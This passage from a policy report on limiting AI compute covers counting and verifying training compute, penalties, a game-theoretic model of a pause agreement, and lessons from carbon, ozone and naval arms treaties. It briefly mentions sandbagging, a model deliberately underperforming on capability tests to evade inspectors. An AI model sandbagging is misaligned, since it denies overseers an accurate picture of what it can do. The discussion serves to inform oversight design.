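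Erben and colleagues compared such estimates with hardware-based ones for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In the earlier example, the leader had used 60 units under a common total of 100. If the regulator set the leader's starting balance using an estimate that was too low by a factor of 1.4, it would count only 43 units of past use, leaving the leader with 57 units instead of 40. The formula also covers only the training of known models, so figures for past experiments have to come from the developer's own records.

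Enforcing a capability limit doesn't require records of past compute use, but inspectors must test the developer's best model, even if the developer uses it only internally. According to Erben and colleagues, results depend on how testers phrase their prompts, and most benchmarks cover narrow skills. A model may also fail a test because the testers didn't bring out what it can do, or because the developer trained it to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Combining many benchmarks into one score would reduce some of these problems.

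The inspector must also be confident that the developer has no better model elsewhere, and compute records can help. A developer whose complete record shows 10²⁶ FLOP cannot itself have trained a model that took 10²⁷, though it could have stolen one. The inspector can also use a model's performance to check the records, since a model that performs far better than its reported compute would predict deserves a closer look.

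### How a small error builds up

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute every year but reports only 95, which is its yearly allowance. At the end of year five, an inspector corrects how the developer measures its use but doesn't revise the old records.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the yearly figure | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the running total | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

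The yearly test is accurate again from year six, while the running total stays 25 units too low until someone reconstructs the first five years. Without the correction, the running total would be 50 units too low after ten years, which is more than half a year's allowance. The developer uses the same extra compute under both rules, but only the cumulative limit carries past errors into later years.

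Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. If each yearly figure is typically 5 units too high or too low, the total after ten years is typically off by 5 × √10, or about 16 units. Regulators of a cumulative limit should therefore worry most about errors that consistently make reports too low.

A tolerance for small items can have this effect. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave operations out of their detailed tracking if those operations together take less than 20% of training compute. They consider this acceptable because the EU's threshold only needs to sort models by order of magnitude. But 20% of a binding five-year total is a year's allowance.

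### What should count?

Two 2025 documents give detailed rules for counting compute. Erben and colleagues wrote theirs for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to help apply the AI Act's threshold. Casper and colleagues propose seven general principles meant to prevent developers from gaming such rules. The two groups disagree on several of the largest items.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
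|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | Count | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count, together with the original training |
| Synthetic data | Count | Leave out if other models could reuse it |
| Distillation | Count the teacher's training too | Count the teacher's inference, but not its training |
| Freely available models from others | Leave out | Count the training behind the parameters that the new model takes over |
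| Work that only reduces risks to society | Leave out | No exemption |

Erben and colleagues don't count failed experiments because these advance knowledge in general rather than one model. They exclude most synthetic data for a similar reason, and because nobody can tell from a finished dataset how much compute it took, since a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep only the best one. They do count data that depends on the current state of the model, such as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count, so excluding it is open to challenge.

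If a developer pays to use another company's model and doesn't know how much compute its queries took, Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the amount, for example from the price. The developer would have to file an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption, which auditors could check. Free models are generally exempt, but regulators may want to count one that the developer itself released recently, perhaps within the past six months. Otherwise the developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used.

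The broader count works better for a limit on each developer, because a count that left out experiments would leave most research unrestricted. It is also easier to check, since the inspector doesn't have to assign experiments to models. Only compute from outside the developer, such as queries to another company's model, then needs special rules.

It is harder to decide whether safety work should count towards the limit. Exempting it avoids penalising developers for being careful, and Casper and colleagues would require developers to show that the exempt work doesn't improve capability. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because many safety techniques also make models more useful. Developers also gain more from labelling research as safety work when the limit is stricter.

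Developers can also combine several models into one. If the models started from the same base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the extra training of each. If a system joins existing models and activates only some of them at a time, they would count only the largest, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule, though they have seen no sign of it.

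When two companies merge, the regulator must decide whether the merged company gets one limit or two. This choice matters most under a cumulative limit. Suppose each company has a total limit of 100 units, and the leader, which has used 60, buys the follower, which has used 30. If the merged company keeps both limits, it can put the 110 units they had left between them into one project, which neither could have done alone. If it gets a single limit of 100, it has only 10 left. A yearly limit requires the same choice, but use in earlier years doesn't count against the allowance.

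A developer could avoid a cumulative limit by moving its staff and models to a new subsidiary with no past compute use. Casper and colleagues' rule that formal partners count as one developer would cover many such cases. A cumulative limit would also need a rule that past use stays with the models, whoever owns them.

### Who could check and enforce?

Cloud companies already keep many of the records that a per-period limit needs, because they bill customers according to which chips they rent and for how long. Erben and colleagues point out that these records give an upper bound on a customer's training compute, and that more detailed measurements could narrow it. Governments could also require cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. For a cumulative limit, the regulator would have to combine the records of every provider a developer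 has ever used. A cloud company's records are less independent evidence when the company belongs to the same corporate group as the developer.

Chip makers and their suppliers could together help regulators track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. As *How to Catch a GPU* describes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking chips this way is most of what a cap on chips requires, but it would reveal little about how owners use their chips afterwards.

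Auditors inside data centres and companies could fill that gap. They could watch for tampering and rerun part of a declared job to check whether it gives the declared result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Capability limits depend most on auditors, since neither cloud companies nor chip makers can test an internal model.

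Only governments can fine a developer or shut down a data centre. They can also demand documents and protect employees who report violations. A government's main weakness is that most data centres are usually outside its territory. About 75% are outside Europe, for instance, so Erben and colleagues expect the EU to need help from the United States and others. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, was a step towards government oversight. It required companies to report very large computing clusters and cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

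### How good is verification today?

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the problem into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. It describes the first two as technically feasible with known methods, although some details remain unsolved. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can stop production at the few factories that make AI chips.

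Switching chips off as a fallback could disrupt services that people depend on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore discusses ways to let permitted work continue, such as re-running samples of declared work. More ambitious proposals would have chips record their own activity in a form that inspectors can trust. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for a complete system of this kind didn't exist yet.

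Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only 15%. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and owners could conceal larger ones too. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

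Chips that inspectors miss matter more under a strict limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for one training run, in about three days. They would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in some other proposals. Training methods that link many small sites would add to the problem, because inspectors could no longer ignore small sites.

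### What penalty deters a breach?

As with the bonds discussed earlier, a penalty deters a developer that cares only about its expected payoff if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

If a breach is worth $1 billion and inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter a developer who keeps the gain when caught. If the authority also takes the gain away, a further penalty of just over $1 billion is enough.

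Fines of this kind could deter ordinary overuse, which might bring a slightly better product. A breakout is harder to deter because it aims at a decisive lead, which may be worth far more than any fine and may let a company or country refuse to pay. Others must also detect a breakout early enough to respond, so a finding made a year later may be useless even if it would justify a fine.

The type of compute limit affects how early a breakout becomes visible. Under a per-period limit, a sudden surge in compute use is itself a violation. Under a rising cumulative limit, a developer that has saved two years' allowance can triple its use for a year before breaking the rule. A fixed cumulative limit gives even less warning, since a developer may use its entire allowance at once. A regulator could limit how much allowance developers may save or use in any one month, which would bring the rule closer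 to a per-period limit.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies this reasoning to two countries that agree to pause capability research for 36 months. Both continue their safety research, and their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader stays paused until it finds out, and the follower catches up in the meantime.

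The time the follower would need to catch up through a secret programme falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months by month 24, because it has more and more chips it could divert. Detecting cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start, but too slow for a breakout that began in month 12, when catching up takes 8.61 months.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. Each country's payoff, before the cost of monitoring, is:

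- 2.5 if both keep the pause
- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it stays paused while the other advances.

There is no fine, but if the follower is caught in time, the leader resumes its own research and both end up racing. A successful breakout gains the follower 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and being caught leaves it 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 worse off than success. To deter a breakout, the chance of detection must therefore be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

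Discoveries arrive at random, at a rate of m per month. If the follower needs w months to catch up, the chance of discovering its breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence then requires

m ≥ 0.383/w,

so halving the catch-up time doubles the monitoring that the countries need. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Since both gain 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, neither will pay for more than m = 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can hold together only while w is at least 6.89 months.

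| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Even before then, the cheapest monitoring that is enough to deter a breakout would miss 68% of breakouts. That level of monitoring deters a government that weighs average outcomes, but it might not satisfy one that wants to be safe from surprise.

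Gan calculates how the last workable month changes with other assumptions:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
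| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never worthwhile |

Halving the cost makes the agreement last almost until its planned end. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the model no longer applies.

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the probability of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The agreement model assumes a 10% probability of catastrophe when both countries comply, and Gan reduces it by the same proportion, to 6.8%. Each country then has more to lose by breaking out and is willing to pay for more monitoring.

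These results also depend on how much a country values control over the outcome, which this model sets at 4, compared with 1 for survival. Under Gan's formulas, doubling the value of control to 8 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the necessary chance of detection from 32% to 50%, and cooperation stops being worthwhile around month 11 instead of month 18.9.

### How far to trust the dates

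Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The model also assumes that discoveries are always true and public, that a country cannot stop a breakout once it has begun, and that the countries don't renegotiate. The monitoring costs don't account for secrets that inspections might reveal. Even while cooperation is worthwhile, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

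A more questionable assumption is that the follower gains its advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind but still reach the end of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something important with its temporary lead. Gan also assumes that a secret advance by the leader always takes 12 months to become decisive. If growing compute shortens that time too, the last workable month falls to 12.4.

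The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. Gan's development scenario puts the probability of catastrophe in a race at 80%, while the agreement model assumes 40%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement becomes workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts almost no time at the same monitoring cost.

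### Limiting hardware as well

The finding that catch-up time shortens is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds whenever the follower's research capacity can grow while capability stays fixed. When Gan lengthens the full-speed climb from 18 to 36 months, the last workable month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1.

Like the limits on compute use discussed earlier, a capability limit therefore becomes harder to hold over time unless hardware is also limited. Under Gan's equations, if both countries stopped adding computing capacity when the pause began, and a secret programme could use only existing chips, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up at any point in the pause. This is longer than the 12 months it needs at the start of Gan's scenario, because its computing capacity no longer grows during the breakout. The catch-up time would also stay well above the 6.89 months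 needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

Freezing the amount of hardware would limit services for customers, so a government might prefer to slow the growth of hardware instead. Either measure would rely on tracking new chips, which is a comparatively reliable part of verification. Neither measure would remove chips that a country had hidden before the agreement, so the search for existing hardware would have to come first.

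## What happened when arms and pollution were limited by stock or by flow?

No government has capped a developer's total compute, so nobody has seen how developers behave under such a limit. But governments have limited weapons and pollution for about a century, using both yearly limits and fixed totals. The European Union's carbon market is the best example of the effects of banking, which means saving unused permits for later use.

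### Saved allowances in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) covers power stations, factories, flights and ships. Each allowance lets a company emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. The EU issues a limited number of allowances each year and lets companies save unused ones for later years, so for the market as a whole the scheme works much like a rising cumulative limit.

Companies had saved 1.75 billion allowances by the end of 2012, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl attribute this surplus to the economic slowdown that began in 2008, which reduced emissions, and to the credits companies could use from projects that cut emissions in other countries. The Commission counts about 1.1 billion of these credits in the five years to 2012. Without them, the surplus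 would have been about 0.65 billion if nothing else had changed.

Companies could bank the allowances they didn't use during the slump and use them to emit more later, which they couldn't have done if unused allowances had lapsed every year. The surplus also kept the price low. Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*, reports that allowances cost well under €10 a tonne in 2015, when the EU decided to create a reserve to absorb part of the surplus.

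The reserve has operated since 2019 and follows a fixed rule:

| Allowances in circulation at the end of a year | What the reserve does over 12 months |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Takes 24% of that number out of upcoming auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Takes the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Fewer than 400 million | Adds 100 million to the auctions |

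Since 2023, the EU has also invalidated all allowances in the reserve above 400 million. By the end of 2024 it had invalidated 3.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. That is almost three years of emissions at the 2025 level.

The number of allowances in circulation had fallen to 1.02 billion by the end of 2025. *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026), by the campaign group Sandbag, estimates that year's emissions at 1,139 million tonnes, so these allowances would still cover about 11 months at that rate. Sandbag also counts allowances that the EU holds back but could still release, which brings its total to 1.9 billion.

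The scheme no longer has a fixed cumulative total, because the reserve makes the total fall when companies save a lot of allowances. At the end of 2025 the surplus was between 833 and 1,096 million, so the reserve will take exactly the excess over 833 million, about 190 million. If a company had saved one more allowance, the reserve would have taken one more from the auctions. The reserve was already full, so under the rules then in force the EU would have invalidated the one added to it. The company could still use the allowance it saved, but the total for everyone would have shrunk by one.

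*Optimal Stabilization in an Emission Permits Market* (2018) models a rule of this kind over two periods and finds that it can raise welfare substantially. Weak early demand is a sign that the original total was too generous, and the rule corrects for this without a new political decision. The EU may give up part of this correction, because the Commission proposed in April 2026 to end the invalidation and keep the allowances as a buffer. They could return to the market if the surplus fell below 400 million.

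The scheme's effect on emissions is harder to determine. The Commission says the EU's domestic emissions fell by 39% between 1990 and 2024, mainly because of the ETS. But the scheme only began in 2005, so it can't explain the first 15 years of that fall.

A compute regulator could copy the reserve and issue fewer new allowances whenever developers have saved too many. The main difference is that the EU scheme covers thousands of plants, so no single company's savings could endanger the others, while a handful of AI developers would hold most of the compute allowances. A developer that had saved two years' worth could use them to overtake its rivals.

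### Yearly limits that fall to zero

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty limits how much of these gases each country may produce and consume every year.

For the main CFCs, richer countries had to freeze production and consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut them by 75% from January 1994 and end them from January 1996, except for a few essential uses. *The Montreal Protocol* (2013), a summary of the treaty's timetable, shows that developing countries had about ten years longer. Their freeze began in July 1999, and they had to cut production and consumption to 85% below their own baseline by 2007.

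Under these limits, richer countries could produce at the 1986 level for four and a half years and at a quarter of that level for another two, or 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 years' worth of 1986 production in total. A yearly limit that reaches zero on a fixed date therefore also limits the cumulative total, but nobody can use that total early.

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows a country to transfer part of its production limit for a given year to another country, as long as the two stay within their combined limit. This lets countries concentrate the remaining production in fewer factories without producing more. Countries may not borrow from the next year's limit.

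A treaty like this could move production to countries that haven't signed. UNEP's *Article 4*, which covers trade with non-members, therefore required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from January 1990. A non-member could still make CFCs for its own use, but it couldn't expand by selling to members. Whenever another country joined, the remaining non-members lost a customer, so the ban cost them more.

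According to a WTO overview, the negotiators cared most about wide membership, a realistic timetable and the freedom to adjust the rules as scientists learned more. Members used that freedom to tighten the original timetable for CFCs.

The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* credits the treaty. It cites projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Full recovery would therefore come 70 years after richer countries stopped producing the main CFCs, because the gases already in the atmosphere take decades to break down. Ending a flow stops the stock from growing but doesn't remove what has already accumulated. Halting AI development would likewise leave existing models in place, so the state hazard would remain.

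It isn't clear how much of this success came from the trade ban, since manufacturers also found substitutes for CFCs. Customs officers can stop a shipment of gas or chips, but they can't stop a developer from renting chips in a non-member country over the internet, because only data crosses the border. A compute treaty would therefore have to forbid using foreign data centres as well as importing foreign hardware.

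### When does the timing of emissions matter?

Governments can also tax pollution, and economists have studied when a tax works better than a cap. They usually start from the fact that companies know better than the regulator how much it costs to cut emissions. A tax fixes the cost of the last tonne cut but leaves total emissions uncertain, while a cap fixes total emissions but leaves the cost uncertain.

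Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived a formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap:

advantage = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of cutting one more tonne. C″ is how steeply that cost rises as companies cut more, and B″, which is negative, is how steeply the benefit of each further cut falls. A positive result favours the tax.

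For example, let σ² be 1 and C″ be 2. If B″ is −1, the result is 0.125, so the tax is better. If B″ is −4, the result is −0.25, so the cap is better because the damage from each additional tonne rises quickly as emissions increase, and even a small overshoot does a lot of harm.

Weitzman's formula applies to pollutants whose damage depends on how much companies emit now. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, extend it to pollutants that accumulate, such as carbon dioxide and CFCs. A fraction k of the stock remains from one year to the next, and a dollar of damage next year counts as β dollars today. Let g be how steeply damage rises with the stock and b how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises. If the regulator has to fix the whole path in advance, the tax is better only when

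g/b < (1 − βk²)/β.

A cap controls the future stock of pollution exactly, while a tax leaves it uncertain because it depends on how companies respond. Exact control is more valuable when the pollution lasts a long time (k close to 1) and the regulator cares about the distant future (β close to 1). As k and β approach 1, the right side of the rule gets smaller, so the cap is better for a wider range of pollutants. If no pollution remains from one year to the next, k is zero and the rule is almost the same as Weitzman's.

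For carbon dioxide, Hoel and Karp use a discount rate of 3% and a half-life of 139 years. The right side is then about 0.04, which is 2,000 times their higher estimate of g/b, 0.00002, so the tax is better than the cap. The EU nevertheless chose a cap. Hoel and Karp also find that the difference between the two instruments almost disappears if the regulator can adjust them very often.

The same model helps show when timing matters. If the pollutant has a half-life of 139 years, 95% of a tonne emitted today is still in the atmosphere ten years later. The stock at that point is nearly the same whether companies emit the tonne now or at the end of the ten years, so a limit on total emissions controls it well. If the half-life is one year, less than 0.1% remains after ten years. Damage then depends almost entirely on recent emissions, so a yearly limit works better.

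Early emissions of a long-lived pollutant can still do more harm, because they cause damage for more years. State hazard from AI works the same way. Step hazard is more like a short-lived pollutant if it rises more than proportionally with speed, because a slower pace then reduces the total harm.

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, dispute the case for a carbon tax over a cap. They point out that an invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions today will also reduce emissions in future years. The future stock will then be smaller, so a tonne emitted today will do less harm. The ideal response to the invention is therefore a moderate extra cut, but companies cut too much under a tax and make no extra cut under a cap. Karp and Traeger find that, for plausible parameter values, the cap can be better, particularly if the technology spreads slowly and most of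 its effect on emissions comes later.

A better algorithm makes each FLOP more valuable to a developer, which raises the developer's cost of restraint. It also makes each FLOP more dangerous, which raises the benefit of restraint to society. Under a tax, developers would therefore use more compute just when each FLOP had become more dangerous. Weitzman's correction for such cases lowers the tax's advantage over a cap by c/C″, where c is the covariance between the cost and the benefit of restraint. In the example with B″ = −1, the tax loses its entire advantage once c exceeds 0.25. This is an argument for capping compute instead of only taxing it, though nobody has estimated these quantities for AI.

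One of Weitzman's examples of steeply changing benefits is the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. A country gains little from weapons beyond that level and loses a great deal if it falls short, so arms treaties set quantities.

### A fixed total for rival navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. In Washington in 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage each could own. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) sets these totals:

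| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the US total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The five countries also had to abandon their building programmes. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* reports that they had to scrap over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons they could keep.

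The totals came with a ten-year pause in building. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), a country could then replace a ship once it was 20 years old, but the new ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain was allowed two new battleships during the pause because its existing ones were inferior. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the pause to the end of 1936. The navies therefore had a limit on their total and a limit close to zero on new construction, a combination like the one that performed well in the earlier hazard examples.

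Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the total allowed to the United States, its main rival. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the United States when the negotiations began, and its GDP was 18% of America's. The limit was slightly better than Japan's position at the time and far better than what it could expect from an unrestricted race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would make the American fleet less of a threat. Moderates in Japan also feared the cost of a race. A laggard in AI with much less money than the leader might accept a smaller total for the same reasons.

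Competition moved to ships that the totals didn't cover. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build. Navies ordered many cruisers close to that size, until the 1930 treaty also capped cruiser tonnage for the three largest navies. The totals didn't cover aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons either. Countries could also rebuild old battleships, adding up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines.

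The opposing group in the Japanese navy had always considered war with the United States inevitable and wanted to prepare as thoroughly as possible. Its influence grew in the 1930s, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty. The treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936. A new treaty that year, which Japan didn't sign, kept limits on individual ships but dropped those on each navy's total tonnage. Its text, held by the National Library of New Zealand, lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but only if every Washington signatory agreed by April 1937. Japan didn't agree, so the maximum went back to 16 inches.

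The capital-ship limits held for almost 15 years and ended when Japan legally withdrew, not because it secretly broke them. The limits didn't change what Japan's leaders wanted, and the agreement lasted only as long as those leaders preferred it to an arms race.

A country above its naval limit could also reduce its total tonnage by breaking up a battleship in front of witnesses. A developer cannot undo compute it has already used, so a cumulative compute limit can restrict a leader's future use but can't lower its total to meet an agreed ratio.

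### More warheads on the same missiles

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Under the agreement, *SALT I* (1972), neither could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits:

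| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |

A country could add submarine tubes beyond the starting number only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The freeze therefore limited each side's stock of launchers but let it modernise them.

Launchers were easy to count by satellite, but their number was an increasingly poor measure of destructive power. The United States had already begun to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology called MIRV. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972), a US briefing paper, projected that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on America's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding launchers, so the average missile would carry nearly two warheads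 instead of one.

The United States continued this programme under the freeze, which barred it from adding launchers it didn't intend to build anyway. It had not added strategic missiles since 1967, according to Russian Life (2007), and the briefing paper confirms that it had no plans for more land-based launchers.

The Soviet Union appeared to give up more. Its ICBMs had risen from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, and it was deploying about 200 a year, which would have added 1,000 over another five years. But according to the American briefing paper, the Soviet Union may not have wanted more than it already had. The Soviet Union later fitted MIRVs too, and its heavy missiles could carry larger payloads.

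The reference article *SALT Treaties* concludes that the agreement placed only modest limits on strategic missiles. It notes that the United States accepted fewer launchers partly because it had more warheads and bombers. The unequal launcher totals made sense only because the freeze did not cover those other weapons.

Negotiators soon tried to limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a framework with equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which at most 1,320 could have MIRVs, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* describes. But limiting launchers alone still left room for more warheads on each.

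A compute limit would have the same problem, but it would develop much faster. Fitting missiles with new warheads took years, and MIRVs were expected to roughly double the number of warheads on the Minuteman force. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, then after five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, a given amount of compute would be equivalent to 243 times as much at the start.
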